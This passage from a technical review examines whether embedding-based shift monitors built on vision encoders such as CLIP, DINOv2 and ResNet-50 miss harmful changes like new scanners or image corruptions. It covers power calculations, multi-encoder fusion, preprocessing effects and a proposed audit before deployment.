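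The datasets also came from different laboratories, so the scanners may not have caused all of the loss. Differences in how experts labelled the cells could also have contributed, and a test on the images could not detect them.

### Changed verdicts in road scenes

A shift can be harmful without moving embeddings very far. *Task-Aligned Stability Analysis of Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving Hazard Detection* (Richards, 2026) compared how far image corruptions moved CLIP's embeddings with how much they changed a hazard score. The study applied seven kinds of corruption, each at five strengths, to 2,000 photographs taken from cars.

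The score compares an image with short descriptions of hazards, such as "a pedestrian crossing the road", and of safe scenes, such as "a clear lane ahead". With image embedding $f(x)$ and text embeddings $u_a$, all of length 1, it is

$$\Lambda(x)=\max_{a\in\text{hazards}} f(x)^\top u_a-\max_{a\in\text{safe scenes}} f(x)^\top u_a.$$

A positive score means "hazardous" and a negative one "safe". The table shows how often each corruption reversed this classification and the rank correlation between how far an embedding moved and how much its score changed.

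| Corruption | Correlation | Verdicts reversed | Hazardous to safe | Safe to hazardous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion blur | 0.46 | 24.2% | 20.1% | 4.2% |
| Part of the image covered | 0.27 | 17.8% | 2.5% | 15.3% |
| Gaussian blur | 0.59 | 16.2% | 13.5% | 2.7% |
| Low light | 0.55 | 15.4% | 12.0% | 3.4% |
| JPEG compression | 0.71 | 10.8% | 10.2% | 0.7% |
| Fog | 0.35 | 10.8% | 5.1% | 5.8% |
| Lower resolution | 0.62 | 5.9% | 4.1% | 1.8% |

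Motion blur reversed the most verdicts, almost a quarter, although its correlation was only moderate. Most of these reversals turned a hazardous verdict into a safe one, while covering part of the image mainly did the opposite. Richards did not compare the verdicts with labels, so the figures show how often verdicts changed but not whether accuracy fell, and some reversals may have corrected mistakes.

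JPEG compression moved the embeddings substantially but had a comparatively small effect on verdicts. Motion blur and covering part of the image changed the score more than their effect on the embeddings would suggest. A monitor that responds to overall embedding movement might therefore overweight compression and underweight camera shake. This is an inference, because Richards measured individual images and did not run a shift test.

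The results also fit the argument about shared encoders. Richards derives a limit on how much the score can change when the image embedding moves a given distance, assuming that the closest descriptions stay the same. They often don't, and after motion blur only 31% of images kept the same closest hazard description. A looser limit holds without that assumption. Every text embedding has length 1, so neither maximum in the formula can change by more than the distance the image embedding moves. The score can therefore change by at most twice that distance, and the verdict cannot change if the embedding does not move.

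In practice, judging by Richards's plots, the score changed by at most about 0.05–0.07 times the movement, so the reversed verdicts must have come mainly from scenes that already scored close to zero. How often a small movement reverses a verdict depends on how many images score near the classifier's threshold, which a test on embeddings alone does not measure.

### Accuracy and the movement of class averages

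Alvandi and Rezaei (2025), in *Revisiting Theory of Contrastive Learning for Domain Generalization*, found a closer link between movement and accuracy. They used CIFAR-10-C, a version of the CIFAR-10 photographs with 15 kinds of corruption at five strengths, and a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10 with a contrastive loss. For each corruption, they measured the average distance that the mean embeddings of the ten classes moved:

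$$\hat\Delta=\frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=1}^{10}\lVert\hat\mu_k-\hat\mu'_k\rVert,$$

where $\hat\mu_k$ is the mean for class $k$ in the original images and $\hat\mu'_k$ is the mean in the corrupted ones. Their classifier assigned each image to the class whose original mean had the largest inner product with the image's embedding. Its accuracy fell roughly in a straight line as $\hat\Delta$ grew.

Their theory predicts a penalty that grows at most linearly with the shift in class means. If embeddings have length at most $R$, no class mean moves by more than $\varepsilon$, and the loss changes at a rate of at most $L$, the shift adds at most $2LR\varepsilon$ to the upper bound on the classifier's loss. The paper's final inequality subtracts this term, but the derivation supports adding it. If it were subtracted, a larger shift would give a better guarantee.

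In this experiment, the corruptions that did the most damage also moved the class means furthest, so the embeddings did not hide them. But the classifier used the same encoder that supplied the measurements, so the result provides little evidence about a separate task model. The measure also requires labels that a hospital's monitor would not have. Without labels, an analyst could compare only the overall means, which might stay the same if two equally common classes moved in opposite directions. In a second experiment, Alvandi and Rezaei estimated the original means from clusters instead of labelled classes and found the same pattern, but they still needed labels to match the clusters to classes.

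### The closest case

The closest work to a full demonstration also uses CIFAR-10-C. In *Tippett-minimum Fusion of Representation-space Diffusion Models for Multi-Encoder Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Bhuyan (2026) trained a model of the distribution of DINOv2 embeddings for ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs, then used it to identify corrupted ones. Its AUC was 0.57, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing, while the same method with a ResNet-50 reached 0.98. Blur and noise had little effect on the DINOv2 scores, which supports invariance as the cause. But Bhuyan did not measure how much accuracy a task model lost on the corrupted images.

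The monitor's weakness is also partly due to how it uses the embeddings. When Bhuyan instead measured each image's distance to its nearest neighbours among the same DINOv2 embeddings, the AUC rose to 0.87. *Bridging CLIP with DINO* (2026) gives another reason not to call DINOv2 fully invariant. On CIFAR-10-C, its measure of how well the embeddings separate the classes varied by about 0.13 between corruptions for DINOv2 and 0.06 for CLIP.

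Moreover, an AUC of 0.57 describes a detector that judges one image at a time, and a monitor can combine many weak signals. If nothing has changed, the AUC estimated from $n$ reference and $n$ new images has a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{6n}$. A one-sided test at the 5% level has a 50% chance of detecting a true AUC of 0.57 when

$$\frac{1.645}{\sqrt{6n}}=0.07,$$

which gives about 92 images per side. A few hundred images could therefore be enough to detect these corruptions reliably as a group, even with the detector that performed close to chance on individual images.

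## Can the choice of encoder predict the blind spots?

Knowing how developers trained an encoder narrows down its likely blind spots but does not predict them reliably. Measuring how the encoder responds to artificially altered images is a better predictor, at least in the one experiment that compared such measurements with detection results. That experiment covered only three encoders and one benchmark of small photographs. A hospital would still need to test its own monitor, because blind spots also depend on preprocessing, the type of test and the number of images.

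### Predicting from the training method

Ericsson and Gouk provide the cleanest evidence because their three MoCo-v2 encoders differed only in their augmentations. The resulting invariances largely carried over to real photographs, where the augmentations had a statistically significant effect in five of eight comparisons.

The list of augmentations was a poorer guide to how strong an invariance would be. The default encoder and the encoder trained only on blur and colour changes used the same blur augmentation, but blur moved the default encoder's embeddings much further. None of the three encoders was trained on rotation, yet cosine similarity after rotation was 0.70 for the encoder trained on crops and flips, 0.45 for the default encoder and 0.09 for the one trained on blur and colour changes.

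Prediction is harder for publicly released encoders, which also differ in architecture and training data. Bhat and colleagues placed some DINOv2-trained pathology encoders in their sensitive group and others in their invariant group. These encoders also varied in their response to a 90° rotation of the tiles, with a similarity of 0.95 for Virchow2 and 0.92 for Prov-GigaPath, but 0.73 for UNI2-h and 0.72 for Phikon-v2.

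Ramos et al. and Stojnić et al. found that strong colour and blur augmentations make encoders less sensitive to cameras and image processing. Sensitivity also falls when camera settings are less correlated with the subjects of the training images, but a list of augmentations doesn't show how strong that correlation is.

The robustness results that developers report also leave the question open, because they measure a classifier's accuracy rather than how the embeddings move. *DINOv3* (2025) reports that DINOv3 was more robust than rival encoders on ImageNet-C, a set of corrupted photographs. A classifier can stay accurate because corruption hardly moves the embeddings, in which case a monitor might miss the corruption. It can also stay accurate because the embeddings move in directions that the classifier ignores, and a monitor could easily detect that.

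### Measuring sensitivity with mild blur and noise

Bhuyan's study of corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs, in which DINOv2 did poorly, also tested whether a simple measurement could predict such results. Bhuyan enlarged the photographs from 32 × 32 to 224 × 224 pixels and computed embeddings with CLIP, DINOv2 and ResNet-50. For each encoder, Bhuyan used both the raw embedding and a version with every number standardised using the training images.

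Bhuyan then trained a diffusion model on each variant. Diffusion models usually turn noise gradually into realistic images, but they can also estimate how probable a given sample is. Bhuyan used them to compute a log-likelihood for each embedding, which is low if the embedding is unusual for an ordinary CIFAR-10 photograph.

To measure sensitivity, Bhuyan slightly blurred ordinary test photographs, added random noise and recorded how far the average log-likelihood fell:

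$$\Delta\mu=\mu_{\text{clean}}-\mu_{\text{altered}}.$$

The table compares this fall with how well each variant separated ordinary photographs from those in CIFAR-10-C.

| Encoder | Embedding | Fall in log-likelihood | AUC on CIFAR-10-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | standardised | 81 | 0.568 |
| DINOv2 | raw | 93 | 0.569 |
| CLIP | raw | 180 | 0.887 |
| CLIP | standardised | 282 | 0.907 |
| ResNet-50 | raw | 691 | 0.926 |
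| ResNet-50 | standardised | 4,171 | 0.981 |

The two measures rank the six variants identically, and the first requires no images from the benchmark.

Bhuyan also calculated what share of the variation in log-likelihood came from differences between the ten CIFAR-10 classes. This share predicted how well each variant detected new kinds of object. Its rank correlation with the AUC for separating CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100, a collection of other kinds of object, was 0.77. DINOv2 did best on that task, with an AUC of 0.96. ResNet-50, the best encoder for detecting corruption, did worst, with 0.70–0.77.

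### How much does a perfect ranking prove?

The six variants come from only three encoders, and variants of the same encoder have similar results. A random ranking of the three encoders would be right one time in six. The order within each pair adds some evidence, but the AUCs of the two DINOv2 variants differ by just 0.001.

The measurement also resembles the benchmark, since it uses blur and noise, which make up about half of the corruptions in CIFAR-10-C. Bhuyan warns that the ranking may not hold for other changes, such as weather effects, and recommends alterations that match the expected shift. *Embedding Shift Dissection on CLIP* (2025) tested the same version of CLIP and found that noise moved its embeddings much further than any other alteration tested, while changes in brightness and contrast moved them very little. A test with blur and noise could therefore make CLIP seem suitable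 for detecting an exposure fault that it would largely miss.

The fall in log-likelihood also depends on the length and scale of the embedding. ResNet-50's embedding has 2,048 numbers and CLIP's has 512, so the same small change in every number could produce a larger total fall for ResNet-50. Dividing the fall by the standard deviation of the log-likelihood on ordinary images would give a fairer comparison, because detection depends on how large the fall is relative to that ordinary variation.

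Even a correct ranking would not explain why the encoders differ. CLIP and DINOv2 are vision transformers, while ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, and the three also differ in their training data and training objectives. The experiment therefore cannot show that augmentation alone caused DINOv2's result.

CLIP's AUC of 0.89–0.91 contradicts Bhuyan's introduction, which describes CLIP as nearly blind to corruptions. The description fits DINOv2 better, but only with the diffusion model, because the nearest-neighbour method did much better on the same embeddings.

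### From single images to batches

To convert an AUC for single images into the batch size a hospital would need, suppose the scores of ordinary and altered images follow normal distributions with the same variance, whose means differ by $d$ standard deviations. Then

$$\mathrm{AUC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt2}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. A one-sided test at the 5% level that compares the average scores of two batches reaches 80% power when each contains

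$$n=\frac{2(1.645+0.842)^2}{d^2}=\left(\frac{2.487}{\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{AUC})}\right)^2$$

images. If only one new image in ten is altered, as when a new scanner handles a tenth of the patients, the difference between the averages is a tenth as large and the test needs about 100 times as many images.

| Detector | AUC | Images per side, all new images altered | Images per side, one in ten altered |
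|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, diffusion model | 0.568 | 210 | 21,000 |
| DINOv2, nearest neighbours | 0.867 | 5 | 500 |
| CLIP, diffusion model | 0.907 | 4 | 350 |
| ResNet-50, diffusion model | 0.981 | 2 | 140 |

The last column leaves out the extra variation in a mixed batch, which would raise the ResNet-50 figure to about 160. Even the weakest detector would be adequate for a hospital that replaces its only scanner and tests a few hundred images, but it would be nearly useless if the scanner were one of ten.

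The assumption of normal distributions does not fit all of these detectors. With a threshold that classifies 95% of one group correctly, it predicts that ResNet-50 will misclassify 10% of the other group, close to the 9% that Bhuyan reports. It predicts 41% for CLIP and 53% for DINOv2 with nearest neighbours, but the reported figures are 55% and 75%. A likely reason is that CIFAR-10-C combines mild and severe corruptions, so the average AUC can be high even when many mildly corrupted images get scores similar to those of clean images.

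Results for separate corruptions show how much the strength of a corruption matters. *DisCoPatch* (2025) reports such results for MOODv2, a detector that uses the encoder BEiTv2, on corrupted ImageNet photographs. The table adds the number of images per side, calculated with the formula above, with small numbers rounded up.

| Corruption | AUC, mildest level | Images per side | AUC, strongest level | Images per side |
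|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.542 | 560 | 0.622 | 64 |
| Contrast | 0.596 | 105 | 0.864 | 6 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.632 | 55 | 0.933 | 3 |
| Defocus blur | 0.696 | 24 | 0.954 | 3 |

A hospital that tested only strong blur might conclude that three images were enough, then need hundreds to detect a small change in brightness. A team also cannot always estimate the result at one strength from the result at another. For elastic distortion, which warps the image, the AUC at the five levels was 0.60, 0.76, 0.63, 0.71 and 0.87.

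### Combining several encoders

If a hospital doesn't know which change to expect, it can use several encoders and raise an alarm when any one of them indicates a shift. Bhuyan did this for individual images with Tippett's test, which uses the smallest of several p-values:

1. Convert each log-likelihood into a p-value, the share of held-out ordinary images with a lower log-likelihood.
2. For each encoder, take the smaller p-value of its two variants and recalibrate it, because the smaller of two p-values tends to be lower than a single one.
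3. Take the smallest recalibrated p-value across the encoders, and flag the image if it is below a threshold that 5% of held-out ordinary images fall below.

The table gives the AUC of this combination for three kinds of unusual image and shows what happened when Bhuyan left out each encoder in turn.

| Encoders used | House numbers | New kinds of object | Corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.951 | 0.943 | 0.961 |
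| Without CLIP | 0.829 | 0.948 | 0.961 |
| Without DINOv2 | 0.958 | 0.830 | 0.972 |
| Without ResNet-50 | 0.963 | 0.953 | 0.834 |
| Best single encoder | 0.977 (CLIP) | 0.964 (DINOv2) | 0.981 (ResNet-50) |

The combination did well on all three, but the best single encoder always did better. The gap can be larger than in these results. When the ordinary images came from CIFAR-100, the combination's AUC on house numbers was 0.806, compared with 0.903 for CLIP alone.

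This seems to conflict with an inequality in the paper. If $p_k$ is the p-value from encoder $k$, then for any threshold $\tau$,

$$P\big(\min_k p_k<\tau\big)\ \ge\ \max_k P(p_k<\tau).$$

The inequality holds because the smallest p-value is below $\tau$ whenever any of them is. But it uses the same threshold on both sides, and so ignores false alarms. With three independent tests and a threshold of 0.05, the false-alarm rate would be $1-0.95^3$, or about 14%. Restoring it to 5% requires a threshold of

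$$\tau=1-0.95^{1/3}\approx0.017.$$

Suppose only one of the three encoders responds to a new scanner, and a test with that encoder alone would have 80% power. The stricter threshold lowers its power to about 64%, and restoring 80% takes about 42% more images. The Bonferroni correction in Roschewitz and colleagues' Duo detector has almost the same effect.

The stricter threshold can be a small drawback compared with the protection that several encoders give against choosing the wrong one. Under the normal approximation, a hospital that used only DINOv2 with the diffusion model would need about 210 images per side to detect the corruptions in CIFAR-10-C. Adding CLIP and ResNet-50 would reduce this to at most three, even with the stricter threshold.

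The encoders' scores are correlated, with rank correlations of 0.17–0.39. Bhuyan sets the final threshold from the smallest p-values of held-out images, which accounts for this dependence. A hospital could do the same for batches with a permutation test. For each reassignment of the images to "old" and "new", it would recompute the result for every encoder and keep the smallest p-value.

### Invariance from preprocessing

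An encoder can seem invariant to a change that preprocessing removes before the image reaches it. *Attributing Preprocessing Invariance in Spectral Foundation Models* (Wei and Wu, 2026) studies this problem in Raman spectroscopy, which identifies materials by how they scatter laser light. Laboratories process the resulting spectra differently, so developers test whether a classifier trained on spectra processed one way still works on spectra processed another way. If it does, they may attribute the success to the encoder.

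Wei and Wu write the model as $f(x)=g(R(x))$, where $R$ is a fixed normalisation step and $g$ is the trained network. If $R(t(x))=R(x)$ for some change $t$, then $f(t(x))=f(x)$ whatever $g$ is, so even an untrained network would seem invariant. They prove that subtracting a measure of the centre and dividing by a measure of spread removes exactly the changes of the form $ax+b$ with $a>0$. The scanner in the earlier example, which multiplies every pixel value by 1.3 and adds 10, makes a change of this form.

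Wei and Wu's main model had 2.7 million parameters and was trained on 815,000 spectra. In the original evaluation, it retained 18 percentage points more of its accuracy across procedures than a classifier on raw spectra. This advantage disappeared when they excluded pairs of procedures for which the normalisation removes the difference. Across six datasets, accuracy after a change of procedure was 50.5% with the model and 52.0% with its normalisation alone, and the difference was well within the margin of error.

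Comparing the trained encoder with an untrained copy separated the invariance due to training from the invariance due to normalisation. For changes that the normalisation removes, both encoders' embeddings moved by less than 0.001% of their length. For changes that it does not remove, training raised accuracy from 42.0% to 47.4%.

The order of operations also matters during training. Wei and Wu trained a small network on spectra with random changes of scale and offset, applied either before or after normalisation. They then measured how far the embeddings moved when such changes were applied after normalisation. The movement was 0.334 without training, 0.336 after training with the changes applied before normalisation, and 0.041 after training with them applied afterwards. A training recipe can therefore include an augmentation without making the encoder invariant to it.

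In one test, the encoder made embeddings move less but did not protect the classifier. Two methods of calculating a spectrum's slope gave embeddings that differed by 0.163 before training and 0.054 after it. But a classifier trained with one method and tested with the other reached only 56.1% accuracy in the worse direction, compared with 77.8% using normalisation alone. A small movement in the embeddings therefore does not show that a change is harmless.

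A team can easily run the same check on images by preprocessing an original and an altered version and comparing the results before they reach the encoder. Wei and Wu count a change as removed if every value differs by less than 0.001 in at least 99% of samples. If preprocessing removes a change, replacing the encoder won't help, but the hospital could record each image's mean intensity and contrast before normalisation and monitor those.

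An encoder may also be sensitive to a shift for reasons other than its training. Rahbar (2026), in *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining*, tested whether the embedding of a brain scan could be used to identify which of six centres had made the scan. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, two pretrained encoders scored 0.948 and 0.926, while an untrained copy scored 0.956. A classifier that used only the scan, shrunk to 12 × 12 × 12 values, scored 0.95. A change of centre may therefore be detectable without any pretrained encoder.

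*Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) found a similar problem with simple drawings. It measured how well information about position carried over between two drawing styles. CLIP scored 0.34 and an untrained copy scored 0.31. An untrained ResNet-50 did better than the trained one.

### An audit before deployment

A monitoring team could use these findings to look for blind spots before relying on an encoder:

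1. List the changes in acquisition that could plausibly occur, such as a new scanner, a different compression setting or a gradual loss of focus.
2. Imitate each change at several strengths, and check whether it survives preprocessing.
3. Measure the monitor's detection power at the batch size the hospital will use, including cases where only some of the images change.
4. Measure how much worse the task model performs on the same altered images.
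5. Repeat the measurements on real images of the same patients or tissue from different devices.

The first step relies mainly on what the hospital knows about its equipment. The encoder's training recipe can suggest which changes to test first, but a change should stay on the list even if nothing in the recipe suggests that the encoder is invariant to it.

For the second step, there is evidence that simple edits imitate new scanners poorly. Sharma and Tapadiva's DinoBloom encoder, for example, was invariant to artificial stain changes but failed on a real scanner. Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) tested this more systematically in *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*. They trained pneumonia classifiers on PadChest X-rays from one of two scanners, measured how performance changed on the other, and then tried to reproduce that change by editing images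 from the original scanner.

Stammel and colleagues used five standard edits: gamma correction, contrast, brightness, sharpening and blur. The effects of sharpening best matched the real changes in performance, but the correlation was only 0.30. They also trained a generative model to redraw an X-ray as if it came from the other scanner while preserving the patient's anatomy. With these images, the correlation was 0.93. On mammograms it was 0.69, and the drop in performance predicted from the generated images was substantially too small for one scanner.

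The correlation of 0.93 is less precise than it seems. Its 18 data points come from two scanner changes, one that reduced performance and one that improved it, and much of the correlation comes from the difference between those two cases. Kendall's rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the results, was 0.49. The generative model also needs images from the new scanner, though not diagnoses, so it cannot imitate a scanner that has no images yet.

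Stammel and colleagues did not test whether a monitor would detect the generated images as often as real ones. A generative model can leave faint traces in its images, and an encoder might respond to those instead of the imitated scanner's effects. A team could check this by having the model regenerate images without changing the scanner and seeing whether the monitor still raises alarms.

Roschewitz and colleagues provide support for the third step. They measured detection power on real images from different equipment by drawing 200 samples for each shift, which gives an estimated power of 80% a standard error of about 3 percentage points. The team should also test unaltered images to measure the false-alarm rate, and use different patients in the reference and altered sets, as would happen in practice. Repetition matters because a single split can mislead. On one split of the brain scans,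 Rahbar found a clear advantage for pretraining in 5 of 30 comparisons of clinical and demographic predictions, but over 50 splits the advantage remained in only one comparison.

The test must also be the one the hospital will use. In *Fréchet Radiomic Distance (FRD)*, Konz, Osuala and colleagues (2024) tried to tell breast MRIs taken on Siemens scanners apart from a reference set taken on GE scanners by measuring how far each image's features were from the reference average. The AUC was 0.43 with features from a network trained on ImageNet, 0.35 with features from one trained on medical images, and 1.00 with 464 hand-designed measurements of brightness and texture.

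The scanner change made a model that outlines the breast less accurate. Its Dice score, which measures overlap with the correct outline, fell from 0.883 on GE images to 0.747 on Siemens images. For glandular tissue, the score fell from 0.696 to 0.446. With either network, a monitor that flagged only images far from the reference average would have missed the problem.

But this doesn't show that the networks were invariant to the scanner. An AUC below 0.5 means the Siemens images tended to be closer to the reference average than the GE images, so the features did differ between scanners. By the earlier formula, a test for unusually small distances would need about 42 independent images per side to detect an AUC of 0.35. An auditor who used the wrong test could therefore mistake a weakness in the test for a blind spot in the encoder.

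Konz and colleagues also provide evidence for the fourth step, because they measured feature distances and segmentation performance on the same blurred and sharpened images. Two of the distances tracked the performance loss fairly well on breast MRI, but on brain MRI several distances rose while performance hardly changed. If the team sees a large task loss at a strength where the monitor's power is still close to 5%, it has found a harmful blind spot. If the task loss and the power are both low, the blind spot may be acceptable.

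Pathology has suitable data for the final step. *SCORPION* (2025) contains 480 matching regions from 48 slides, each scanned on five machines. Regions from one slide resemble each other, so the dataset has closer to 48 independent samples than 480. Hou and Huang therefore resampled whole slides when they calculated uncertainty on this dataset. Carloni and colleagues scanned 323 lung cancer specimens on six machines and tested each specimen for mutations in the EGFR gene, which affect the choice of treatment. A team with access to those data could measure a monitor's power and a mutation classifier's loss on the same specimens.

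Chest X-rays are harder to pair, because a second image exposes the patient to more radiation. Stammel and colleagues instead matched groups of patients from the two scanners by age and pneumonia status. A hospital could do the same with its own records, but unmatched differences, such as severity of illness, could still make the scanner change seem easier to detect than it is.
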